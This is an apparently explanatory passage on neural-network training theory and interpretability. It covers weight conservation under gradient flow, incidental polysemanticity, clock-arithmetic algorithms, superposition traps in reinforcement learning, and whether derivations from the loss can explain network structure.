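L = (ab − 2)²

Every pair of weights whose product is 2 has a loss of zero, including (1, 2), (4, 0.5) and (−1, −2).

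To find out which pair training reaches, imagine steps so small that the weights change smoothly. Theorists call this gradient flow. Each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

da/dt = −2(ab − 2)b

db/dt = −2(ab − 2)a

The rate of change of a² is 2a times the first line, and the rate of change of b² is 2b times the second. Both come to −4ab(ab − 2), so the two squares always rise or fall by the same amount. Their difference,

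D = a² − b²

never changes. Training stops where ab = 2, and putting b = 2/a into the formula for D gives

a² = [D + √(D² + 16)]/2

| Starting weights | D | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.20, 0.91) |
| (3, 0.1) | 8.99 | (3.07, 0.65) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−1.41, −1.41) |

The sign of a + b never changes either, so the last start ends with two negative weights. If a + b starts at exactly zero, both weights shrink to zero and training stops there with a loss of 4. That state is unstable, because training leads away from it if a + b starts even slightly above or below zero.

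The loss therefore explains why the product is 2 rather than 1 or 3, because almost every starting point leads to a product of 2. It doesn't explain why one network has weights of 2.20 and 0.91 while another has two equal weights, which depends on where each network started. Fisher's explanation doesn't depend on the starting sex ratio at all. Here the final product doesn't depend on the starting product, but D keeps its starting value throughout training, so an equilibrium explanation works for the product but not for the individual weights.

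*Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) describes the same conservation law for chains of matrices, under any loss that depends only on their product. If we replaced the square in our loss with a fourth power, a start at (2, 0.1) would still lead to (2.20, 0.91). The law also extends to ReLU networks, where we can double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it without changing what the network computes. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow preserves, at each such neuron, the difference between the summed squares of its incoming and outgoing weights.

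Finite steps shrink D only while there is error. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at (2, 0.1), D falls by less than 1% before the error disappears. Noisy targets cause a drift towards equal weights, which Hofmann (2026) analyses in *The Map Behind the Flow*. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, D halves roughly every 7,000 steps.

Weight decay has the same effect, even without noise. A penalty of λ(a² + b²) makes D shrink in proportion to exp(−4λt), whatever the data. With enough training, the first three starts in the table would all end near (1.41, 1.41), and we could explain those weights without knowing where they started. Whether the history matters therefore depends on the learning rule and the length of training as well as the loss.

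Weight decay leaves some structure undetermined in larger networks. Lindsey and Menon prove that, among all chains of matrices with a given product, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squares. Many chains are balanced, because we can rotate a hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next one. This changes what each neuron responds to without changing the loss or the penalty. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that a rotation can make neurons polysemantic even when the features' directions are all orthogonal.

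### Polysemantic neurons by accident

The superposition account attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that polysemantic neurons also form when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and called this incidental polysemanticity.

Their network resembles the toy model of superposition, but has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). It sees one feature at a time. If Wᵢ is the list of feature i's weights to the m neurons, the loss is

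L = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term measures how badly the network reproduces the feature that is present. The second penalises positive outputs for features that are absent. The third is λ times the total activity of the hidden neurons, and it pushes each feature onto as few neurons as possible.

Early in training, interference between features is weak, and the other two terms control what happens. Ignoring a constant factor, a weight of size w grows at the rate

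(1 − |Wᵢ|²)w − λ

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights. Weights above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. As the feature's total weight approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights until only one is left, usually the one that started largest.

Two features start with their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and only the larger weight survives. If the signs are opposite, each feature produces a negative output for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. Nothing then separates them, so the neuron ends up responding to both. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

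n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed this formula, which gives 64 for 256 neurons, 16 for 1,024 and 4 for 4,096. Even with 16 neurons for every feature, a few neurons respond to two features. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the hidden neurons can cause polysemanticity in place of the penalty on activity.

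The loss is the same whether two features share a neuron with opposite signs or have one each. Each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative, and every arrangement that puts no two features in the same place has the same loss. If we assigned n features at random to the 2m places, at most one to a place, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), which is again about n²/(4m). Training produces about as much sharing as a random choice among these equally good arrangements would, so the amount of sharing doesn't need an optimality explanation.

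This result depends on the features never occurring together. A reader of an early version of the work objected that if features sometimes occurred together, polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Two features on one neuron partly cancel when both are present, so sharing would be worse than using separate neurons. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure how the result depends on co-occurrence.

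The objection is correct that sharing would stop being optimal, but it could still persist. Suppose the two features seldom occur together, and we also connect one of them to an unused neuron with a small weight ε. The penalty on activity rises in proportion to ε, while the error from cancellation falls only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε the loss goes up, so gradient descent would leave the features where they are. The shared neuron would then be a stable local optimum, though worse than the alternative. Finding out whether training would still produce such neurons requires the experiment the reader asked for.

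We therefore have two explanations for polysemantic neurons, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes in large trained models. The survey by Shi and colleagues points out that a neuron's mixed responses do not reveal which cause produced them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* ends by calling for research on how far polysemantic neurons can be avoided. The two explanations predict different effects of widening a layer while the features stay the same. Polysemantic neurons caused by a shortage of dimensions should no longer be needed once there is a dimension for every feature, whereas doubling the width should only halve the number of accidental ones. However, we don't know how many features a language model has.

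Polysemantic neurons are also hard to count. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron seem to respond to several concepts may just share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money might be detecting only the word.

### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic?

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers often train networks to do it on a clock with a prime number p of hours, such as 59. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

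In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that trained networks place the numbers around circles and add them by combining rotations. Such a network can give each answer the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the frequency k is a whole number. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. With only one frequency, though, the best wrong answer comes very close. On a 59-hour clock it scores 0.994. If we add up the scores for all 29 distinct frequencies, the correct answer gets 29 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

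Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks use waves like these when other weights would also give every correct answer. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Their currency is the margin, which is the smallest gap, over all pairs of inputs, between the correct answer's score and the best wrong answer's score, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. This currency matches a common way of training. The usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, and when engineers add a very small penalty on the weights, the networks with the lowest sum of loss and penalty come close to the largest possible margin.

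Morwani and colleagues prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are cosine waves of a single frequency.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

A neuron can help with addition because squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, and the product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that gets every answer right without single-frequency weights, but its margin is smaller.

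Trained networks with squaring neurons and the exact penalty the theorem assumes agreed well with it, with nearly all of each neuron's weight in one frequency. In a network with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's squared input weights, so the result holds only approximately outside the case the theorem covers.

Even in that case, the theorem does not determine which neuron carries which frequency. It also allows the waves to have any phase shifts, as long as the shifts of the two input waves add up to the shift of the output wave. Nor does it describe how training reaches such a solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) addresses the same question by studying the training process, and finds that a network can learn its frequencies in separate steps.

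The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) confirm that simple one-layer networks learn every frequency. Networks with more layers, or with an embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input), learn far fewer, and the number grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock. They prove that a few random frequencies are enough. For a 59-hour clock, their formula implies that five random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating the correct answer from every wrong one by more than 0.5. For a clock 100 times larger, nine frequencies have at least a 90% chance of separating them by more than 0.9. Networks can also use a single frequency, but McCracken and colleagues describe these solutions as poor local minima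 that training rarely reaches.

When a network uses only a few frequencies, the loss on the full set of sums cannot explain which ones it uses. Multiplying every number on the clock by 2 and taking remainders keeps every correct sum correct. This relabelling turns a network that uses one set of frequencies into one that uses another set and has the same loss. Which frequencies the network uses must therefore depend on the random seed or on which sums the researchers left out of the training data.

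*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started a disagreement about the algorithm itself by arguing that networks learn one of two methods, depending on their architecture and settings. Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. The "clock" method adds the two angles to get the point at a + b. The "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two positions. For 3 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that gives 8.

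The pizza method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The point halfway between 2 and 6 is in the direction of 4, but nearer the centre than the point halfway between 3 and 5. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on distance to tell the two methods apart.

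If they were right, networks trained on the same task could arrive at different mechanisms, and researchers could not derive the mechanism from the task. McCracken and colleagues replied that the clock and the pizza are different ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that includes the correct one, and the network combines several frequencies to find the answer common to the groups.

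Later that year, several of the same researchers examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency instead of single neurons (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks and found that the inputs to its neurons formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks, and those with the supposed clock architecture were almost indistinguishable from those with the pizza architecture. Training did not produce a clock network, although one is possible in theory.

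Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a real difference in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added or averaged. The neurons in these networks form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions rather than the disc's two. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so they regard both as forms of one solution. That is reasonable for some purposes, but a researcher who wants to know why a network has a disc rather than a torus still needs to look at the architecture.

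| What we want to explain | What explains it |
|---|---|
| Weights in the form of waves | The objective, including the penalty on weights |
| All the frequencies or only a few | The architecture |
| A disc or a torus | The architecture |
| Which few frequencies, and which neurons carry them | Mostly the seed |

The objective determines the answer at the level of detail in the first row, but Morwani and colleagues have proved this only for networks with squaring neurons. People can therefore argue indefinitely about which algorithm a network "really" uses unless they say how detailed a description they mean.

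### Differences between seeds and leftovers from training

Researchers usually average over seeds, but Biderman and colleagues point out that this treats variation between seeds as noise that needs no explanation. That is harmless if seeds differ only in which neurons carry out a computation, but a mistake if they lead to different behaviour. They cite studies of models that are only just able to learn a skill, in which the runs fell into separate clusters, so their average may not describe any single run. The clusters differed in how the models handled new cases, in their internal mechanisms and in the valley of the loss where training ended.

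The variation can also come from the researcher's tools. Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the first network's activity into simpler parts. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different features, so a feature that appears in only one of them may not be a feature of the network under study.

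In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes comparing many runs that differ only in their seed to see whether models with a certain internal structure also handle new cases in a certain way. If the two are correlated across many seeds, they are probably linked. She also looks at timing. One kind of language model became much better at some difficult points of grammar immediately after an internal structure appeared.

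Her example of a vestigial structure, a leftover from early training that she compares to the human tailbone, comes from image classifiers. These often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the networks don't need them to recognise cats.

This is good evidence against the assumption that the networks need these neurons, but weaker evidence that the neurons are vestigial. The tailbone is a vestige because our ancestors had a use for a tail. To show that cat neurons are vestigial too, researchers would need evidence that the neurons helped early in training and then stopped helping. The neurons might instead be by-products that never helped, as Gould and Lewontin said of the chin. To find out which, researchers could block the neurons only at the start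 of training, or only later, and compare the results.

Performance usually means accuracy on new images, while training lowers the loss on the training images. A structure could lower that loss but reduce accuracy on new images, so the experiment also does not show that training failed to minimise its loss.

In the two-weight network, D is a trace of the starting weights, so we know its history completely. It survives training without weight decay because nothing in the loss acts on it, but weight decay removes it. Similarly, if a larger group of weights no longer affects the loss, only weight decay still changes them. With a step size of 0.01 and λ at 0.01, they would halve about every 3,500 steps. Vestiges should therefore be more common in networks with little weight decay or short training. A structure that persists through long training with strong weight decay probably still affects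 the loss, though not necessarily in the way a researcher first assumes.

### When training data depend on the network

So far the training data have been fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so its behaviour determines its training data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, show that such an agent can settle on the worse of two actions even if it always stores features in the best way for its current data.

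The simplest example has three features and two dimensions. The agent chooses action S or E, then has to reproduce two features that are present together. After S, these are either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3, with equal probability. After E, they are either 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The agent loses reward when the two features overlap in its code, and gets a bonus of 0.5 for choosing E.

An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together. Its best code gives them the same direction and puts feature 3 at right angles. An agent that always chooses E does best by letting features 2 and 3 share. The average rewards are:

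| Features that share a direction | Reward from S | Reward from E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (best if the agent always chooses S) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 (best if the agent always chooses E) | −1 | 0.5 |

With the first code, the agent does worse whenever it tries E, so it has a reason to keep choosing S. It would earn 0.5 instead of 0 if it switched to E and then relearned its code, but no small change in its behaviour leads there.

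Shi and colleagues work out what happens if the code always adapts perfectly while the agent shifts gradually towards the action with the higher reward. Both "always S" and "always E" are stable. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent ends up always choosing E if it starts by choosing E more than about 44% of the time, and always choosing S if it starts below that. The earlier example of animals of types A and B had the same form, and Shi and colleagues use the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe selection among competing types.

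A researcher who looked only at the final network could easily misread it. The code is the global optimum for the agent's data, so it would pass any test of whether training had minimised the loss. The researcher could correctly say that features 1 and 2 share a direction because they never occur together in the data. But the features never occur together because the agent avoids E, and it avoids E partly because they share a direction. To explain why the agent is in this state rather than the better one, we have to know where it started.

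Shi and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, traps exist only when there are more features than dimensions, so a third dimension would remove this one. They also construct a larger example in which every feature is equally common after both actions, which shows that traps do not require some features to be rarer than others.

They also trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two groups of agents that started with preferences for different actions developed different patterns of overlap. Their networks were the same size, but on average the two groups ranked the actions in opposite orders by the reward they earned, and their final behaviour differed accordingly. Giving the agents access to situations they had been neglecting during training reduced the interference and raised their rewards, as we would expect if the missing data were helping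 to keep them in the worse state.

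## Explanation, or prediction without mechanism?

An agent caught in one of these traps stores its features in the best way for the data it collects. A researcher who knew the data and the rewards could work out that code without opening the network or watching it train. A sceptic would say that the researcher had predicted the code and explained nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. To explain a structure, we have to show what produced it or how it works.
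2. A derivation from the loss shows neither.
3. So a derivation from the loss only predicts the structure.

The argument combines the demands of two groups. Researchers who take trained networks apart want to know how a structure works, and researchers who study training want to know what produced it. The first premise is too narrow unless we read "what produced it" broadly, and the second is true of only some derivations.

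### Does every explanation need a mechanism?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations its researchers look for. These explanations must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in it, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be open to refutation. The paper contrasts them with explanations by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and by general law. A derivation from the loss looks like a mixture of those two, so it falls outside the definition.

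That supports the sceptic only if every explanation must be mechanistic, which they do not claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also define the field by its search for mechanisms, but they list contrastive explanations, laws and functional roles as other ways to explain. They value mechanisms mainly because someone who knows the parts can intervene on them. They also point out that mechanisms come in levels. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism, but it is itself produced by another mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Every mechanistic explanation therefore stops at some level and takes the behaviour of the lowest parts for granted, so if leaving out a mechanism disqualified an explanation, hardly any would qualify.

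The requirement that an explanation refer to real things is harder to meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues fails it. The study was of networks that memorise their training examples and much later switch to a general method. Varma and colleagues explained the switch by the general method's efficiency, meaning that it gives the right answers higher scores for the same total size of weights. Although no neuron corresponds to efficiency, we can measure both the scores and the weights, and weight decay penalises large weights, so efficiency affects training. The amount of resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter is real in the same way, although no part of an animal corresponds to it.

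A derivation can also show how a structure works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's final output and its intermediate steps match the activity in the network's layers. The derivation for the tiny network passes this test, because someone who worked out before training that the weights should be close to 1 and −1 would know the hidden number for every input and could follow the arithmetic to the output. From the fourth-power loss, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim predicted only that the network would spread its errors over all the features, and they had to look inside it to find the codewords. The sceptic is right that this prediction left the mechanism unknown, but wrong about the tiny network.

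### What a demanding task rules out

Most networks are too complicated for anyone to derive their weights. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that we can still explain why such a system has the form it has, by showing that its task rules out most other forms. One of their examples is a network that Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained in the 1990s to reproduce images accurately while keeping its total activity low. The network developed filters for edges at different angles, much like those in the primary visual cortex, though nobody had built them in. The demands for accuracy and low activity explain why it has such filters.

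Cao and Yamins add that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. They conclude that researchers who want a network to resemble a brain should avoid simplified tasks. Many networks can tell two shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories.

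The principle is true by definition, but it concerns the number of solutions, not their similarity. Suppose a solution is a single number. An easy task accepts any number from 0 to 10, while a harder one accepts only 0 and 10. Two solutions picked at random differ by 3.3 on average in the easy task and by 5 in the harder one. Whether the solutions to a hard task resemble each other is therefore a separate question, which Cao and Yamins treat as empirical. If only one form would work, or if unrelated lineages keep arriving at similar forms, the task explains the form. They accept that the approach explains nothing if several different forms would work and one happened to evolve, because the outcome was then an accident.

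They think object recognition is demanding enough. Networks trained only to classify images predicted the activity of neurons in three visual areas better than untrained networks did, and the network layer assigned to each area matched it better than the layers assigned to other areas. This is good evidence that the task matters, though a network's activity can correlate with the brain's even when their computations differ. Navigation seems to have been less demanding, since most of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks tracked position without grid cells.

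Cao and Yamins mention another way to narrow the options, which is to make the network barely large enough for its task. This is why toy models can work even though their tasks are too easy to constrain the solution. For example, copying two numbers is trivial, and a network with a hidden layer of width two can store them along any two directions at right angles. If the layer has a width of one and the features the numbers represent are rare, the only best solutions are two mirror images.

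When a task has only one solution, we may be able to infer a network's form from its performance, but the task explains that form only if training produced it because of the task. Similarly, if nobody can pass a certain exam without knowing French, a student's pass shows that she knows French but doesn't explain why she knows it. The exam would help explain why if she had learned French in order to pass.

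### Explaining a network by its training

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why models develop their behaviour. They propose measuring progress by three abilities: predicting the results of training, correcting its course while it runs, and designing it to produce chosen properties. They regard these abilities as necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient ones, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier training runs without knowing what causes it.

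This is a fair complaint about curve-fitting, but a derivation from the loss need not use any earlier runs. Biderman and colleagues' own example of good scientific prediction is closer to an optimality argument than to a historical one. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. He based this on what a pollinator would need, without tracing the ancestry of any moth. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

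Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives a fuller account of what evidence from training can add. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to another. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they let a bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supported him. The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individually distinctive markings on their eggs than other birds, and when a host species spreads to an island without such parasites, its eggs lose their markings over the generations.

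Swynnerton's explanation and the camouflage story are both adaptive, and neither traces the steps by which the markings evolved. Biologists could choose between them because they found places where the supposed cause was missing.

Saphra applies the same standard to language models that learn by filling in missing words. Some of their attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on, specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object. Removing these heads does more damage than removing others. Saphra points out that they might be leftovers from early training that the rest of the network has become entangled with, so the damage doesn't show that the model needs them. Across 25 models that differed only in their seeds, the strength of this structure was not significantly correlated with the loss or grammatical ability.

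The training record looked more promising. In retrained models, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, the loss dropped at the same time, and the jump in grammatical ability that Saphra described in her interview soon followed. Saphra and her co-workers then changed the training to promote or suppress the structure. Promoting it made both the structure and the jump in ability come earlier, while suppressing it throughout training left the models poor at grammar.

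The training record suggested the connection, but the intervention provided the strong evidence. Saphra had already written in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions, and that some simple claims need no history, since even ancient people could tell that eyes see. The experiment does not explain why the heads specialise in grammar. A derivation from the loss might explain this if it showed that such heads are the most efficient way to predict missing words.

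Training records can also help researchers avoid mistaking unfinished training for an equilibrium. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters, and suspected that the runs had ended in different basins. But the cluster that handled new cases worse might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually leave it. To check, they examined copies of the models saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

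Simon and colleagues hope to calculate the course of training instead of only recording it. They call the theory they want learning mechanics, and they say it should be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology. One of its established results is that some networks learn the parts of a task in order of strength. We can see why by giving a network a separate pair of weights for each part, where the product u of each pair has to reach a target s. If both weights start small and equal, gradient flow on the loss (u − s)² gives

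du/dt = 4u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, and u reaches half its target after a time of

ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]/(4s)

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ at 0.001, a part with a target of 2 is half learned at time 0.95, and a part with a target of 0.5 at time 3.1. If training stops at time 1.5, the network has learned 99% of the strong part and 4% of the weak one.

The lowest loss requires both parts, so an argument from the optimum alone would be badly wrong about a network that stopped at 1.5. But the equation for its growth is derived from the same loss, together with the learning rule and the starting weights. This derivation gives the steps by which the structure arose, which the sceptic said a derivation could not do.

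Simon and colleagues think interpretability and the theory of training can help each other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions and that only a few matter for any one input, and a theory of training could show when those assumptions hold. Their work, in turn, supplies phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the waves in networks that do clock arithmetic. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, so nobody can derive a dog detector from one. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down for many small, handmade ones. This is a problem for generalising from toy models, where derivations have succeeded so far.

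### Deriving behaviour instead of structure

Some researchers derive a network's behavior from its training task without examining its internal mechanisms. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text. They call their approach teleological, compare it to adaptationist explanation in biology, and cite Gould and Lewontin as a reason not to expect it to explain everything.

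They predicted that models would make more mistakes when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A coded message has one correct decoding. For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every other sentence, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some weight to sentences that are nearly correct. Suppose it treats the coded message as 19 times as likely given the correct sentence as given a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 30 times as common in ordinary text, the decoder will rank it above the correct one.

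McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary probability, they took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the results to make them less probable still. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher (probable or improbable answer) | 51% | 13% |
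| Reverse a list of words (probable or improbable answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message (probable or improbable input) | 21% | 11% |

They also predicted that improbable inputs would matter less than improbable answers. A model has had less training on either, but only an improbable answer also has to compete with more probable ones. In encoding tasks, input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's performance, and it affected GPT-4's less than answer probability did. This difference is useful evidence because a general difficulty with strange sentences would not obviously produce it.

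In biological terms, these errors are by-products. Training rewarded good guesses about text, and people then used the models to decode ciphers. The explanation is contrastive because it addresses why one message is harder to decode than another, not whether a model can decode either. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that the models compute the two factors in Bayes' rule. They also did not change the training objective, so they could not show directly that it caused the errors.

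A later model, OpenAI's o1, came closer to providing that test. It was trained to reason through problems before answering, probably in addition to predicting text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 still decoded only 47% of messages when the answers were least probable, compared with 92% when they were most probable. On the standard tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tests harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order.

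McCoy and colleagues regard both results as support for their approach, since training on reasoning explains the improvement and training on text explains the remaining weakness. But they said in advance that the weakness might shrink or persist, and either outcome would have fit the approach. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of each objective, and predict how large the effect should be.

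These percentages are no guide to how often a current frontier model would fail, because o1 dates from September 2024 and later models are far more capable. The prediction that improbable answers are harder could still hold for them, but only on tasks difficult enough to produce errors. More recently, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced each one. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, but every model favoured some shifts over others. The preferences differed between models, so Internet text in general cannot fully explain them.

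### When networks memorise and when they generalise

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives behaviour much more precisely. It studies in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In one of the paper's three settings, the network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. The training data come from a fixed set of D urns, each with its own mix of colours.

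The network could memorise the D urns and work out which one the balls are coming from, or it could estimate the mix from the draws alone, using a rule that would work for any urn. With eight colours, the best general rule adds one to the count of each colour. If four of the first ten balls are red, this rule gives the next ball a 5/18 chance of being red, or about 28%.

Memorising nearly always gives a lower training loss, so an argument from the loss alone predicts that networks will memorise. In fact, networks trained on many urns behave as if they follow the general rule, and with intermediate numbers of urns they often generalise first and memorise later. To account for this, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks prefer simple solutions and that evidence from training accumulates more and more slowly. They write the log-odds in favour of memorising as

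η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising. The last term measures how much more complex memorising is, estimated by compressing the code and data for each method with ordinary compression software. The predicted behaviour is an average of the two methods, weighted by these odds.

They fitted only α, β and γ in each setting, using a subset of the training runs and stages, and never looked at the weights. Across 72 sets of conditions, the predictions closely matched the networks' outputs. The average R² was 0.97 for a regression task, average agreement was 92% for a classification task, and average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

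The formula also made new predictions. Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which a network should switch to memorising:

N* = (ΔK^β/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed. The time to the switch should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of urns. It did, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve.

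The formula is more than a fitted curve, although it looks like a perfect example for the sceptic because it yields accurate predictions without any examination of the network's internals. It gives a reason why a network generalises rather than memorises under given conditions, and the behaviour changes as it should when the number of urns or the length of training changes. But the preference for simplicity needs its own support, because it has the same role as the extra constraints that biologists add when an animal fails to behave as an optimality model predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues cite independent evidence that networks prefer simple solutions, and their predictions get worse without the assumption. They explain the effect of width less well. Wider networks memorise more, and the formula matches this only because the fitted value of β falls as width increases. They suggest that larger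 models penalise complexity less, but they don't explain why.

The formula also does not specify the mechanism. A network whose outputs are a weighted average of two methods might contain both and combine them, or use a single method that gives similar results. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network, for example by trying to disable memorising and checking whether the network still applies the general rule.

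### A false sense of understanding

The network scientist Petter Holme argues in *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) that people accept explanations by optimisation too easily. We learn from childhood to explain things by goals and purposes, he says, so such explanations feel satisfying whether or not they are correct. His main example is Zipf's law, the pattern in many texts that the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. In the 1950s Benoit Mandelbrot derived such a law from the assumption that language is efficient. The economist Herbert Simon derived a similar one from a process without any goal, in which a writer occasionally adds a new word and otherwise repeats earlier words in proportion to how often they have appeared.

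Holme accepts that some optimisation takes place in language, since common words tend to be short. But he calls this correlation fairly weak and says it cannot account for the accuracy of Zipf's law, so blind statistical processes must contribute too. He therefore requires anyone who explains something by optimisation to show that optimisation is happening, rather than assume it.

A plot of a network's loss can easily show that training lowered it, but it is hard to show that a particular structure helped. If a structure turns out not to lower the loss, a researcher can still say that it lowers the loss plus some hidden penalty. Holme describes a similar move in the social sciences. If someone agrees to mentor a colleague with no thought of reward, a determined theorist can still say that they followed a norm that evolved because it was useful. The theorist has then replaced a decision that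 took seconds with a vague process that took years. A hidden penalty is better justified if someone has derived it from the learning rule.

Mechanistic explanations can also give a false sense of understanding. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders and maps of which parts of an image matter to a network produce plausible interpretations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Some of what looks like a learned mechanism may therefore come from the data or the tool, so mechanistic explanations need tests they could fail, as optimality explanations do.

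### When a derivation explains

"What produced it" can mean the actual sequence of steps or the factors on which the result depended. Sober and Strevens disagreed about Fisher's argument partly because of this ambiguity. A sceptic who insists on the sequence of steps must conclude that Fisher did not explain the sex ratio, which is hard to believe. If the factors are enough, a derivation from the loss can explain a structure, provided the structure did depend on the loss. The cases suggest four conditions for showing that it did.

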